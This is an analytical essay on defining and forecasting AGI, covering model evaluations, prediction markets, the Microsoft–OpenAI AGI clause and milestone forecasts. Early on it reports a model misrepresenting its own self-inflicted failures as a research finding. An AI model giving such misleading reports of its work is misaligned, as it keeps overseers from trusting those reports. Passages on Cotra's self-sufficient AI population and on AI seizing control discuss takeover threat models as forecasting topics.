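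Their colleagues at the research organisation Epoch AI tested models on Epoch's own work, including graphic design and planning research. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) judged the results by the standards they would apply to an employee. The best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average, and Epoch would have rejected or revised their work on every task. In one experiment, Astra set the output limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer, then presented these failures as a key finding about the models it was studying.

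A later round included newer models. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of the six met the employee standard. Epoch is a single small employer with unusual work, so its results may not carry over to an insurance office. But they show that a model can satisfy most of a checklist and still leave a person to find and fix its mistakes. Fable 5.1 usually made an acceptable basic chart on its first try, so Epoch's researchers dropped that task from the test and now partly automate it in their daily work.

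In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026), Ethan Mollick avoids the problem by leaving jobs out of his definition. He defines AGI as an AI that is as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that people can do with a computer. He calls Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI by this standard, but acknowledges that the standard excludes most jobs, in which using a computer is only one task among many.

### Adoption, law and prices

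Waiting to count the jobs that machines replace might seem a simpler way to identify AGI. An employer who replaces a worker with a machine has tested it on everything the job involves, including the parts no benchmark covers, and has risked her own money on the result.

The objection is that employment depends on more than what a machine can do. A law requiring a human doctor could keep a capable system out of hospitals for decades. Companies may be slow to reorganise, or customers may prefer people. Measuring by jobs replaced can also overstate a system's ability, if a firm replaces its call centre with a poor chatbot because it is cheap. Adding a cost clause doesn't solve the problem. If wages double, the limit in the earlier example rises from $600 to $1,200, and a system that costs $1,000 qualifies without any improvement.

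So far, adoption does seem to lag behind ability. *A New Report Reveals Why Robots Aren't Taking Your Job Anytime Soon* (Potts, 2026) describes research by the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis that found less use of AI at work than the industry's claims had suggested. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier* (November 2026) found that demand on Upwork, the source of the Remote Labor Index's projects, was shifting between kinds of work, and that AI-related projects had larger budgets. OpenAI has an interest in that finding, but we would expect the same result if AI were changing freelance work faster than it was eliminating it.

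The usual reply to the objection is "Think feasibility, not adoption." Under that instruction, HLMI and FAOL no longer depend on law and habit, and a question writer could remove the effect of changing wages by fixing them at a given year's level. But nobody can then observe the event directly, so someone has to judge whether a machine could hold a job it doesn't hold.

Another reply is that the delay may be short in the AI industry, where it matters most. Cotra doubts that regulation, culture or physical bottlenecks will delay widespread adoption there by more than a couple of years once the abilities exist, because AI companies are already automating as much of their own research as they can. That argument is plausible for software companies, which face few rules about who may write their code, but much weaker for hospitals, courts and schools. A definition that requires replacement in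 every occupation could therefore still give a date long after machines became able to do the work.

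## Letting companies, panels or votes decide

All the definitions so far require someone to make a judgement, such as whether a Turing test was hostile enough or whether a machine could hold a job. Some forecasting questions therefore name a judge and give little or no definition of AGI. Under these questions, AGI has arrived when a particular company announces it, a panel confirms it, or most of a group agrees that it has.

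The case for this approach is that people will recognise AGI when they see it better than anyone could describe it years in advance. The history of the written lists gives this some support, since the contest behind the weak question's Turing test closed down and the question's limit on SAT papers became almost impossible to apply. A judge in 2030 can consider developments that a question writer in 2020 did not foresee, and can refuse to credit a machine that passes a test by a trick.

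### Markets on an announcement

Kalshi has the shortest rule. Its contract, which the crypto wallet Solflare also lists, pays out if OpenAI "announces that they have attained AGI" by the deadline, and OpenAI is the only source for verifying this. Although Solflare's listing is titled *When will OpenAI achieve AGI?*, the contract would pay nothing if OpenAI built AGI without announcing it.

A second Kalshi market covers any company and has much stricter rules about wording. According to Solflare's *When will any company achieve AGI?*, the company must officially announce that it has achieved, attained, reached or developed AGI. "AGI-like", "AGI-level" and "near-AGI" don't count. Any publicly traded company qualifies, but a private one qualifies only if at least two of the listed business news sources have covered its finances or profile, which keeps out unknown start-ups looking for publicity.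 The rules also ban trading by people who work for the sources or hold material inside information.

Polymarket asks every year whether OpenAI will announce that it has achieved AGI. According to Struct, a site that tracks these markets, the 2025 rule lets the announcement come from OpenAI "or an official representative of the company". Official information from OpenAI is the primary source, but "a consensus of credible reporting" also counts. The same rule applied in Accrue's *OpenAI announces it has achieved AGI in 2024?*, on which people traded $907,000. They traded $358,000 on the 2025 edition, which ended with "No" at 99.9 cents.

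| Market | Deadline | Price of "Yes" | Date of price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kalshi, OpenAI | Before 2027 | 15% | April 2026 |
| Kalshi, OpenAI | Before 2028 | 26% | April 2026 |
| Kalshi, OpenAI | Before 2030 | 44% | April 2026 |
| Polymarket, OpenAI | Before 2027 | 12% | June 2026 |
| Kalshi, any company | Before 2029 | 64% | June 2026 |
| Kalshi, any company | Before 2030 | 71% | June 2026 |
| Kalshi, any company | Before 2031 | 73% | June 2026 |

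The prices for any company have an odd shape. Traders saw a 36% chance of no announcement before 2029, but only nine points of that fell in the following two years. So if the first deadline passed without an announcement, they gave just a one-in-four chance of one by the last. That would be strange if the prices tracked machines, because a laboratory that narrowly missed one deadline would probably succeed soon afterwards. It makes more sense if traders thought that a company willing to say "AGI" would say it early, and that the rest had reasons never to. (Thin trading could also explain it.)

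### What happened in September 2026

All of these prices predate GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on 3 September 2026. At the press briefing, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said "Welcome to the AGI era." According to Axios' *“Welcome to the AGI era,” OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra met the definition. He expected people to eventually date AGI to about this time, and thought "it might be about this model". The AGI Society quotes him as saying, "For me personally, I do think we're there." Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, then said that "AGI has arrived."

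On 10 September the AGI Society pointed out that neither man had specified a definition, a test or a threshold of evidence. It added that they could not have been relying on a generally accepted empirical test for AGI, because none exists.

Brockman's remarks came close to settling the markets but did not clearly do so. Kalshi's rule for any company requires an official and explicit statement that the company has achieved AGI. "Welcome to the AGI era" is not such a statement, and "for me personally" sounds like an opinion rather than a company announcement. Kalshi's shorter rule is less strict about wording but still requires an announcement from OpenAI. Five days after the release, *The Work Now Within Reach* (Friar, 2026), a post on OpenAI's site, introduced Astra as "a major step forward in AI capability", which would not settle either contract.

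Polymarket's rule is the most open to dispute. A company's president is surely an official representative, and a trader holding "Yes" could cite The Next Web's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026) as credible reporting, while one holding "No" could cite Axios, which reported the claim as Brockman's personal belief and noted that he left the verdict on Astra to users. ClearMarket's *Will OpenAI announce it has achieved AGI before 2027?* notes that the rules list several sources but no way to break a tie. Polymarket settles the question through UMA's Optimistic Oracle, where an approved user proposes an outcome, which stands unless somebody challenges it in time. A challenge can end in a vote among holders of UMA's tokens, who may have bet on the answer.

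By early December there seemed to be no public report of a payout on Brockman's remarks, or of a formal dispute over them. *Will OpenAI say GPT-5 is AGI?*, a small Manifold market about an earlier model, counted "statements from key executives" made on release as official communications. Under a similar rule for Astra, "Yes" would have had a strong case. Huang's remark would not have counted in any of these markets, because he was talking about another company's model.

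The reactions in September also give some evidence on whether people recognise AGI when they see it, since they disagreed about whether it had arrived. Days before the release, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had called AGI "a very poorly defined term" and at best "an irrelevant marketing term", according to Hindustan Times' *GPT-6 Astra*. Gary Marcus answered Huang with a checklist of ten tasks that he and the policy researcher Miles Brundage had proposed, of which a machine has to complete at least eight. In October, Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reported that independent researchers doubted that Astra's record scores showed general intelligence. If AGI arrives gradually, though, we should expect people to disagree near the threshold, and they may agree later. Brockman himself spoke of people making the judgement in retrospect.

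### The clause in Microsoft's contract

For nearly seven years, whether AGI existed had legal consequences for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor. Under a clause in their agreement, Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology if OpenAI achieved AGI. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, traces the clause from July 2019, when OpenAI said it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" and that Microsoft would be its preferred partner for selling them.

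The 36-page contract became public in 2026 as an exhibit in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman. According to TechYes' *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026), it used the charter's definition of AGI but with "system" in the singular, so a collection of specialised machines would have been harder to count as AGI. The contract otherwise had the same gaps as the charter, and billions of dollars depended on them.

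The companies apparently tried to close these gaps by setting a profit threshold. In December 2024 the news site The Information reported that, under a 2023 agreement between them, OpenAI would have achieved AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* describes this as adding to the charter's wording, not replacing it. OpenAI was losing money and did not expect an annual profit until 2029, so the threshold was probably years away.

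This profit threshold depended on the *ability* to generate the money, so somebody would still have had to judge a projection of future earnings. Profit also depends on competition and prices, so OpenAI could have built a machine that did everyone's work and still missed the threshold because rivals sold similar machines cheaply.

The judge was also a party to the contract. Fortune (2025) reports that OpenAI alone could decide when it had reached AGI, which gave it possible leverage over Microsoft, and that Microsoft reportedly worried about a premature declaration. In October 2025 the companies changed the procedure. If OpenAI declared AGI, an independent expert panel would have to verify the declaration. Microsoft (2025) set out what would follow:

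- Microsoft's share of OpenAI's revenue would continue until the panel verified AGI.
- Its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would last until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first.
- Its exclusive rights to OpenAI's technology, and its cloud service's exclusive right to offer OpenAI's models to software developers, would last until AGI.
- Its rights to models and products would run through 2032, even for models built after AGI.

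OpenAI stood to keep more of its revenue after AGI, so it had a reason to declare AGI early. The panel addressed this conflict of interest by letting outsiders refuse to confirm a weak claim. It could do less about a late declaration, because the procedure began with OpenAI declaring AGI. The announcement also didn't specify who would sit on the panel, who would choose them or what standard they would apply, so anyone forecasting the panel's verdict would have had to guess all three.

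In February 2026, OpenAI (2026) said in a joint statement with Microsoft that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for determining it were unchanged. The terms that Microsoft (2026) announced on 27 April removed both. OpenAI's payments continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a total cap. Microsoft keeps its licence, now non-exclusive, to models and products through 2032. The announcement does not mention AGI or a panel, but Exame's *OpenAI e Microsoft enterram contrato para AGI antes mesmo da sua criação* (2026) states that no panel remains and that OpenAI has no duty to announce AGI.

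The panel had existed for six months when the companies abandoned it, apparently without ever having a declaration to judge. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal*, the immediate trigger was OpenAI's plan to sell its products through Amazon's cloud. Disagreement about a particular model was not the reason. Still, even with excellent lawyers and a great deal of money at stake, the two companies had tried a definition, a profit threshold and a panel, and ended up using calendar dates. When Brockman welcomed reporters to the AGI era that September, this did not change what OpenAI owed Microsoft. An official declaration six months earlier would have sent the question to the panel.

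### Asking for a majority

A larger group makes it harder for one interested party to control the answer. In its spring 2026 survey, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel of AI experts and superforecasters for the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that AGI exists, and for the year in which this would happen if it did. The institute defined AGI in terms of paid work, so panellists would be voting on whether a system met that definition rather than on what the term should mean.

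The median expert gave an 80% chance of a majority before 2100 and, assuming there is one, a median year of 2050. The superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047. It is easy to misread 2050 as the date by which experts think AGI is more likely than not. It applies only if a majority agrees at some point this century, so the overall chance by 2050 is roughly:

0.80 × 0.50 = 0.40

For the overall chance to reach 50%, the conditional chance has to be 0.50 ÷ 0.80 = 62.5%. The experts' conditional forecast passes 50% in 2050 and 75% in 2065, so it reaches 62.5% in about 2057. That is about seven years later than 2050, the date a headline would quote, though it is only an estimate because it combines medians from two separate answers.

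A majority also takes time to form. Suppose a system meets the definition in 2030, when 20% of the panel accepts that it does, and another 10% accept it each year. The share passes half in 2034, so the answer to the question is 2034. Metaculus avoids this delay on its own AGI questions by dating the answer to when the system became public, even if the vote comes much later. The institute could do the same by asking panellists to agree on a date as well as a verdict. The membership of a panel that runs for decades will also change, so the people who vote in 2050 may be stricter or more lenient than the people who made the forecast.

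The Manifold market *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* borrowed Metaculus's weak AGI question but added that "industry experts" had to agree. When traders pressed him, its creator, Victor Li, said he would resolve it as "Yes" if he thought a system qualified and a majority of industry experts agreed. He conceded that this was vague and promised to use common sense, but he did not name the experts or plan to poll them. One trader asked what would happen if experts agreed on weak AGI although no system had managed Montezuma's Revenge. The rule does not cover that case.

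Li basically expected weak AGI by the deadline, but he bet on "No" because he doubted that the experts would recognise it. He was also trading on a question he would decide himself.

### Incentives

Another trader on Li's market objected that industry experts are biased because they sell the product, and compared relying on them to asking car salesmen how good the car is. Another user replied that tests are flawed too, because language models were doing surprisingly well on them while struggling in actual use. Both were right, and their exchange fairly summarizes the choice between relying on a judge and relying on a list of tests.

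Companies have reasons both to declare AGI and to avoid declaring it. A company gains publicity and perhaps investment from the claim, and Huang's company sells chips to AI developers. But a formal claim may also prompt regulators and plaintiffs to ask what safeguards the company had in place, and a false one in a document for investors could lead to a lawsuit. Kalshi's list of sources for the any-company market includes filings with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. An announcement in one of those filings would be much better evidence than a remark at a press briefing, because the company would risk more by being wrong.

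Markets on company announcements are also vulnerable to insider betting, because employees may know what their company is about to say, and a few of them can decide it. Drew, in *When Will We Reach AGI*, reports that companies are scrambling to stop employees from betting on confidential information, and that wagers on the latest OpenAI model had reached nearly $10 million in a week. Kalshi's ban prohibits such bets, though it may not prevent them. Some economists would correctly reply that insiders make prices more accurate, but these prices forecast what a company will announce, not whether it has built AGI.

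### Meanings that move

A company that decides whether it has built AGI can also change what it means by the term. Earlier in 2026 Brockman told an interviewer that he was "basically 70 to 80% there", R&D World reported. He expected AGI, meaning an AI able to do almost any intellectual task that people do on a computer, within a couple of years. TechYes' *Brockman says we are 80 percent of the way to AGI* (2026) reports that he repeated the upper figure during the Musk trial, where he said that capable models were "not fully connected to the world". By September he thought OpenAI had reached AGI. Astra was a large advance, so he may have applied the same standard throughout. But without a written definition, nobody can tell how much his assessment changed because the model was better and how much because he meant something different by AGI.

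Huang's case is clearer, because he announced AGI twice in 2026, and a forecaster who relied on his word would have recorded two arrivals in one year. When he first said AGI had been achieved, in an interview, he meant that an AI agent could create an app that was briefly worth a billion dollars. He put the odds of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at zero.

New terms don't solve the problem. In 2025 Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, set a target of a fully autonomous AI researcher by March 2028. The Decoder reports that they intended to "define what that means" at that point. This approach relies entirely on recognising success rather than checking it against a list of criteria, but the people who would judge success also set the target.

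Some drift in what judges count as AGI is reasonable, since people learn what matters by using AI systems. Metaculus has edited its criteria too, but readers can compare dated copies to see what changed. Judges could make a similar comparison possible by publishing a definition with each verdict, as the Forecasting Research Institute does with its question.

### Forecasting what people will say

Even an honest judge with a stable definition leaves a forecaster predicting opinion as well as capability. The chance of an announcement by some date has two parts:

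P(announcement) = P(AGI) × P(announcement if AGI) + P(no AGI) × P(announcement if no AGI)

Suppose AGI has a 40% chance of arriving by the deadline, and the company would announce it 60% of the time if it arrived and 20% of the time if it did not. The chance of an announcement is 0.24 + 0.12 = 36%. Now suppose AGI has only a 20% chance of arriving, but the company would announce it 80% of the time if it arrived and 25% of the time if it did not. The chance of an announcement is 0.16 + 0.20, again 36%. A price of 36 cents in a market on the announcement fits both cases, although AGI is twice as likely in the first.

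For some purposes, the announcement itself matters. Until April 2026, Microsoft's lawyers needed to know when OpenAI would declare AGI, whatever the machine could do, and a government might act only once most experts agree. The market price is much less useful to someone who wants to know when machines will be able to do her job or run a laboratory without supervision. She could combine it with her own estimate of how willing companies are to declare AGI, but this is hard to estimate when no company has yet formally done so.

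## Forecasting narrower milestones instead of AGI

Some forecasters who disagree about how quickly AI will bring change agree that AGI is the wrong thing to predict, even in a carefully worded question. Ajeya Cotra, who works for METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, expects enormous changes within years. She believes the term lumps together several important events that forecasters should name separately. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton University, and his co-author Sayash Kapoor expect gradual changes over decades. They believe that no level of ability will bring sudden effects, so none should be called AGI.

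### Cotra's milestones

In January 2026, Cotra wrote in Planned Obsolescence that the term AGI "practically begs to be watered down", because language models are already fairly general and fairly intelligent. She thinks forecasters should choose a milestone to suit their purpose. Hers is to judge whether AI systems could take over the world, so she proposed a "self-sufficient AI population". This is a set of AI systems, together with the chips, factories, power stations and robots that support them, that could keep making copies of themselves indefinitely if every human suddenly died.

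Such systems would have to repair the power grid, mine quartz pure enough for chips and build their own replacements. They would also have to be in place to do this work already. If people still ran the power stations, the AI population might fall short of the milestone even if it was able to run them. Cotra likes this requirement because she expects the AI industry to automate itself as soon as it can, and anyone who doubts that disagrees with her about the future, not just about a definition. She adds that AI systems might seize control earlier, while they still depended on human labour.

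In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra thought a self-sufficient population of AIs might exist within five years and more likely than not would within ten. The journalist Timothy B. Lee, who debated her, thought it might never exist. Cotra suspects that many people who say AGI is already here would find her dates crazy, which is a good reason to ask about this milestone.

The same month, she gave odds for four extreme events by the end of 2026, also in Planned Obsolescence:

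- A 10% chance of near-full automation of AI research, meaning that the leading company could dismiss its whole technical staff and lose less than 25% of its rate of progress.
- A 5% chance of AI that beats the world's leading expert in every field, at a comparable cost in time and money.
- A 2.5% chance of a self-sufficient AI population.
- A 0.5% chance of an unrecoverable loss of control over AI.

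Somebody could reasonably describe any of the first three as AGI, yet Cotra considered the first four times as likely as the third.

She admitted that the 25% limit was arbitrary. Later in 2026, also in Planned Obsolescence, she proposed three thresholds for any sector of the economy. A sector reaches **adequacy** when machines can make at least some progress in it without people. It reaches **parity** when losing the AI systems would slow it more than losing the people, and **supremacy** when it would do better without people. Farming hasn't reached adequacy, because tractors would stand idle if nobody could work. Chess is past supremacy, because a human adviser only makes the computer play worse.

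Suppose an AI company makes 100 units of progress a month. If it would make 10 without its people and 40 without its AI systems, it has passed adequacy but not parity. If it would instead make 60 without its people, it has passed parity too. It reaches supremacy once it would make more than 100 without its people.

Cotra applies the three thresholds to both AI research and AI production, which includes chips, factories and power, making six milestones. She expected adequacy in AI research within a couple of years, parity perhaps a couple of years later, and supremacy within another year. The production milestones would then depend mainly on deploying AI widely and building enough robots.

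These definitions are clear, but nobody can observe the events directly, because no company will dismiss all its researchers as a test. Cotra concedes that adequacy could be reached without anyone noticing. A forecasting question about any of the six would therefore need a judge, as many questions about AGI do.

### The argument against any threshold

In *AGI is not a milestone* (AI as Normal Technology, 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor contrast AGI with the atomic bomb. The bomb clearly worked, and it changed world politics almost at once. They don't expect AGI's arrival to be obvious or its effects to be sudden.

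They argue that a technology has little economic effect until people adopt it. Electricity, computing and the internet took decades to spread, because firms had to develop products, train staff and reorganise. As machines take over some tasks, people move to others. Growth also depends on the slowest sector, so cheap scientific discoveries would not help much if another part of the economy limited growth.

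Narayanan and Kapoor make a similar argument about danger. They distinguish a system's capability, which is its capacity to solve tasks, from its power, which is its ability to change its surroundings and depends on what people let it do. A model may be able to design a medical experiment, but it cannot run one on patients unless someone allows it to. They expect business incentives and regulation to keep such power limited. This argument is less convincing than the economic one, because it depends on how companies behave while competing to sell systems that need less supervision.

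They also think every kind of AGI definition fails. If a definition refers to effects on the world, as the one in OpenAI's charter does, nobody can check whether a system meets it until AI has spread through the economy. If it refers to humanlike understanding, nobody can observe that understanding reliably. If it refers to benchmark scores, developers can raise the scores without making the system useful. They conclude that people could identify AGI only in retrospect.

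Narayanan and Kapoor go too far when they write that a company's declaration of AGI would have no implications for businesses. Until April 2026, Microsoft could have lost some of its rights to OpenAI's technology after such a declaration. They acknowledge a more serious exception themselves, which is that some effects might be sudden after all if AI systems could speed up AI research without limit. They want early warning of this, but point out that definitions of AGI don't provide it, since a machine could meet one while being far from improving itself, or the reverse.

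In his July 2026 conference talk, published by AI as Normal Technology as *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan said that no laboratory achievement would suddenly put everyone out of work, but that people should take self-improvement seriously. He and Cotra had earlier discussed one reason to expect slow progress, in *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* Products such as travel-booking agents have to fail in real use before developers can correct them, and customers may not want to be the test subjects. That limit matters less for software that AI companies write for themselves, so both sides have reason to watch the automation of AI research.

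### The Automated Coder

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for AI 2027, an April 2025 scenario in which AI automates its own development, publishes forecasts of when a narrower milestone, the Automated Coder, will arrive. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) defines an Automated Coder as an AI so useful for programming that the leading company, if forced to choose, would give up its human programmers before its coding AI. This is Cotra's parity threshold applied to programming alone. An Automated Coder doesn't have to be able to choose research topics, hold a conversation or move a robot.

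To estimate when an Automated Coder will arrive, the group uses a model of how AI improves with "effective compute", a measure that combines computing power with better algorithms. The model projects how fast effective compute will grow, but forecasters have to supply the amount an Automated Coder needs. The group estimates this amount in three ways, and each forecaster decides how much weight to give each one.

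**Time horizons.** METR tests models on programming tasks and estimates the task length at which a model's chance of success falls to 50%. Length is the time the task takes a human expert who is new to the project, not the time the model spends on it. In January 2026, according to Cotra's predictions, the record was 4 hours 49 minutes, for Claude Opus 4.5. She expected it to reach 24 hours by the end of the year, but by early March she thought that was too low.

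Some people use the time horizon as a substitute for AGI because its units are easy to understand and nobody has to choose a threshold. Forecasting the Automated Coder does require a threshold, and Lifland and colleagues don't know what time horizon corresponds to that milestone, or whether any finite one does. They also report strong disagreement about how much the trend will accelerate, which can change the forecast date greatly.

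A 50% success rate is also too low for most long projects. If a project requires five such tasks in a row and nobody corrects failures, the chance that all five succeed is about 3%. Success also depends on the type of task. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* describes success on very large software jobs, but only where the result is easy to check. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that data from inside OpenAI and Google show far shorter horizons on real work, and that the gap is widening. His analysis uses little or no data from Anthropic, which had not released comparable detail.

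**Coding speed-up.** Lifland and colleagues prefer to estimate how many times faster AI makes a company's programmers. A speed-up of 1 means no help, so they subtract 1 and assume that the remainder doubles at regular intervals. Daniel Kokotajlo's central guesses in August 2026 were a present speed-up of 2, a doubling time of five months, and a speed-up of 20 when the Automated Coder arrives. The wait is then:

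5 months × log₂((20 − 1) ÷ (2 − 1)) ≈ 21 months

That gives May 2028. The date depends heavily on the present speed-up, which nobody knows well. An earlier METR study found a speed-up of between 1.04 and 1.2, though METR thought this was too low because programmers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Anthropic's staff estimated an average of 4 in April. With the other guesses unchanged, a speed-up of 1.2 moves the date to May 2029, and 4 moves it to September 2027.

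METR (2026) tried to infer the speed-up from output. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. METR calculated that if the new code is as good and as concise as the old, researchers have become more than twice as productive under every standard economic model it tried. That condition is doubtful, because AI can produce a lot of unnecessary code.

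The leading AI company's annualised revenue has grown about tenfold for every 15-point rise on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. Lifland and colleagues extend that relationship to guess the revenue a company would have when it first built an Automated Coder. They acknowledge that revenue also depends on profit margins and how much computing power a company devotes to customers.

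Kokotajlo was struck that all three methods gave him similar dates. The agreement is encouraging but not strong confirmation, because the same person chose the inputs for each method. The group admits it may have leaned unconsciously towards its existing views, although it mostly avoided looking at the results while choosing inputs. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) objects that forecasters extend the trends that are easiest to measure, when they want to know how close AI is to doing AI research.

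### How the dates have moved

The chart in the August update, by Lifland and colleagues, gives these dates for the Automated Coder:

| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Brendan Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Eli Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

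Forecasters still disagree even when they use a precise definition. Lifland's median is more than two years later than Kokotajlo's, partly because he allows more for unknown mistakes in the model and for shortages of training data. All three forecasts are conditional on AI advancing as fast as is technically feasible, so the dates don't apply if governments or companies deliberately slow down.

The group's forecast dates have moved both later and earlier. In January 2026, The Independent's *AI 'could be last technology humanity ever builds'* reported that the group's revised model put autonomous coding in the 2030s rather than 2027. By April, Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). In August, his median moved to November 2027.

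A larger change came on 10 November. METR had estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as before, and that AI probably caused most of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, the chance of such a large effect by November had been below 4% in even the most aggressive version of the group's model. The model's near-term forecast was badly wrong, and the group had not yet settled on an explanation.

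The November update focuses on a stronger milestone, the Superhuman AI Researcher, which is reached when a company would choose automated researchers alone over a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. All the forecasters in the group now expect it in 2027, if nobody substantially slows development. Such a system could presumably also code, so they must expect an Automated Coder by then too. They give a 35–65% chance that AI better than top experts at virtually all mental tasks will arrive before 2028.

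Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of the Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, objects mainly to the next step, from automated AI research to superintelligence. He argues that METR's findings are evidence about automating AI research, not about mastering every other field, where a shortage of data might hold AI back. This disagreement would have been much harder to find if both sides had been forecasting "AGI".

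### Ten tasks and a bet

In December 2024, Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage agreed on ten tasks for a bet, which Brundage wins if AI can do at least eight of them by the end of 2027. In *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, they call eight successes strong evidence of generality. They left out physical tasks so that the bet would not depend on advances in hardware.

If Marcus loses, he gives $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses. If Brundage loses, he gives $20,000 to a charity that Marcus chooses. Both men promised to donate their own amount whatever happens, so the bet decides only who chooses the charity. The odds therefore don't imply that Brundage is at least 91% sure of winning, as they would in an ordinary wager.

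A panel of judges, chosen by agreement, decides whether each task is feasible at modest cost, for example $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of work, even if nobody has done it yet. Developers may adapt a system to a task, but ten completely separate systems would not count. The judges may wait until after the deadline to rule, so the right-hand column below is an estimate.

| Task | Position in December 2026 |
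|---|---|
| Follow a new film's plot and humour, and summarise it without spoilers or inventions | Probably feasible |
| Answer questions about a new novel that go beyond the literal text | Probably feasible |
| Write biographies and obituaries of New York Times quality without invented facts | Probably feasible |
| Learn the basics of almost any new video game within hours and solve original puzzles in it | Probably met |
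| Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases | Probably feasible |
| Reliably write over 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain-language request | Uncertain |
| Write Pulitzer-calibre books, both fiction and non-fiction, almost unaided | Not met |
| Write Oscar-calibre screenplays almost unaided | Not met |
| Make paradigm-shifting, Nobel-calibre discoveries almost unaided | Disputable |
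| Convert mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check | Very likely met |

The evidence is best for proofs. Planned Obsolescence (2026) reports that formal proof checkers had verified AI results on more than a dozen open questions by August. The AGI Society noted that GPT-6 Astra has since formalised the Navier–Stokes proof. But the bet's clarified terms are strict, requiring success on 20 out of 20 papers from different areas of mathematics.

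On games, Astra's near-perfect ARC-AGI-3 score shows that it can learn unfamiliar puzzles, and Claude Fable finished Pokémon FireRed in about 50 hours. But in one project, agents with software built specially for the card game Slay the Spire 2 won six of ten runs at the lowest difficulty and none of 21 runs two levels higher. The bet requires only the basics, so these losses probably don't rule out a pass.

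The budget makes the biographies and legal briefs easier than they look, because a developer could use it to check every fact and citation against a database. It helps much less with literary quality, and in August Cotra still called AI agents' writing poor.

Even if AI can do the other seven tasks, Brundage needs at least one of the books, the screenplays and the discoveries. His best candidate is the Navier–Stokes proof, but mathematics has no Nobel Prize, and the judges might not consider one proof a paradigm shift. If they reject it and AI's writing doesn't improve, Marcus wins. In January 2025, 54 forecasters on the Metaculus question *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Marcus an 83% chance, but that forecast predates nearly all of this evidence.

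### The case for keeping a single term

A single term is still useful. A school system planning for the 2030s needs a rough idea of when machines will be broadly as able as people, and six dates about AI laboratories don't provide one. Voters and legislators need a word they recognise. A lasting term also makes forecasts easier to compare over time. The AI Futures Project has used a superhuman coder, an Automated Coder and a Superhuman AI Researcher within about a year and a half, and readers have to know how these differ to tell whether its forecast dates have changed.

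Models can also reach a narrow milestone without the change it was supposed to signal. Epoch AI cites GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of professional tasks, on which models matched human experts while the economic effects of AI remained muted. Second Thoughts' *Toward Better AI Milestones* describes a recurring cycle in which someone proposes a test that seems to require intelligence, a machine passes it, and people decide that the test never required intelligence. *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, by Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, argues that success on chosen tasks is not enough to show general intelligence.

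Cotra's own forecasts for 2026 illustrate the problem. In August she found that several AI systems had earned perfect scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad, but that AI was still far from organising a wedding for 100 guests unaided. Her milestones were arriving 30–50% faster than she had predicted. She didn't automatically raise her odds on the extreme events, partly because she had chosen tasks that were easy to specify, and those tend to be easier for AI.

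This is a good reason not to treat any one milestone as a substitute for AGI, but using the single term "AGI" doesn't remove the problem. OpenAI's president thought AGI had arrived in September 2026 and many researchers did not, so a school planner who relied on the term would still have had to ask what each of them meant by it.

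## How programs learned to play Montezuma's Revenge

Under the weak question, a system has less than 100 hours of play to explore the 24 rooms of Montezuma's Revenge. The time limit is the hard part of the test for programs trained by reinforcement learning. One such program visited all 24 rooms in 2018, more than a year before Aguirre wrote the question, but it took about 74 times as much play as he would allow.

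### The game

Robert Jaeger was 16 when he developed Montezuma's Revenge, which Parker Brothers published in 1984. The player guides an explorer, Panama Joe, through an underground Aztec pyramid. Joe collects jewels, keys and tools such as torches, and has to avoid skulls, snakes, laser gates and disappearing floors. In the Atari 2600 version that researchers use, each level has 24 rooms, and the screen shows only the one Joe is in. He finishes a level by reaching a treasure room. The levels are nearly identical from the third on.

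*Exploration in Feature Space for Reinforcement Learning* (2017) lists what Joe must do to get the key in the first room. He climbs down a ladder, jumps to a rope, jumps from there to a raised platform, climbs down a second ladder, walks left, jumps over a skull and climbs another ladder to the key. The player scores nothing until Joe has the key.

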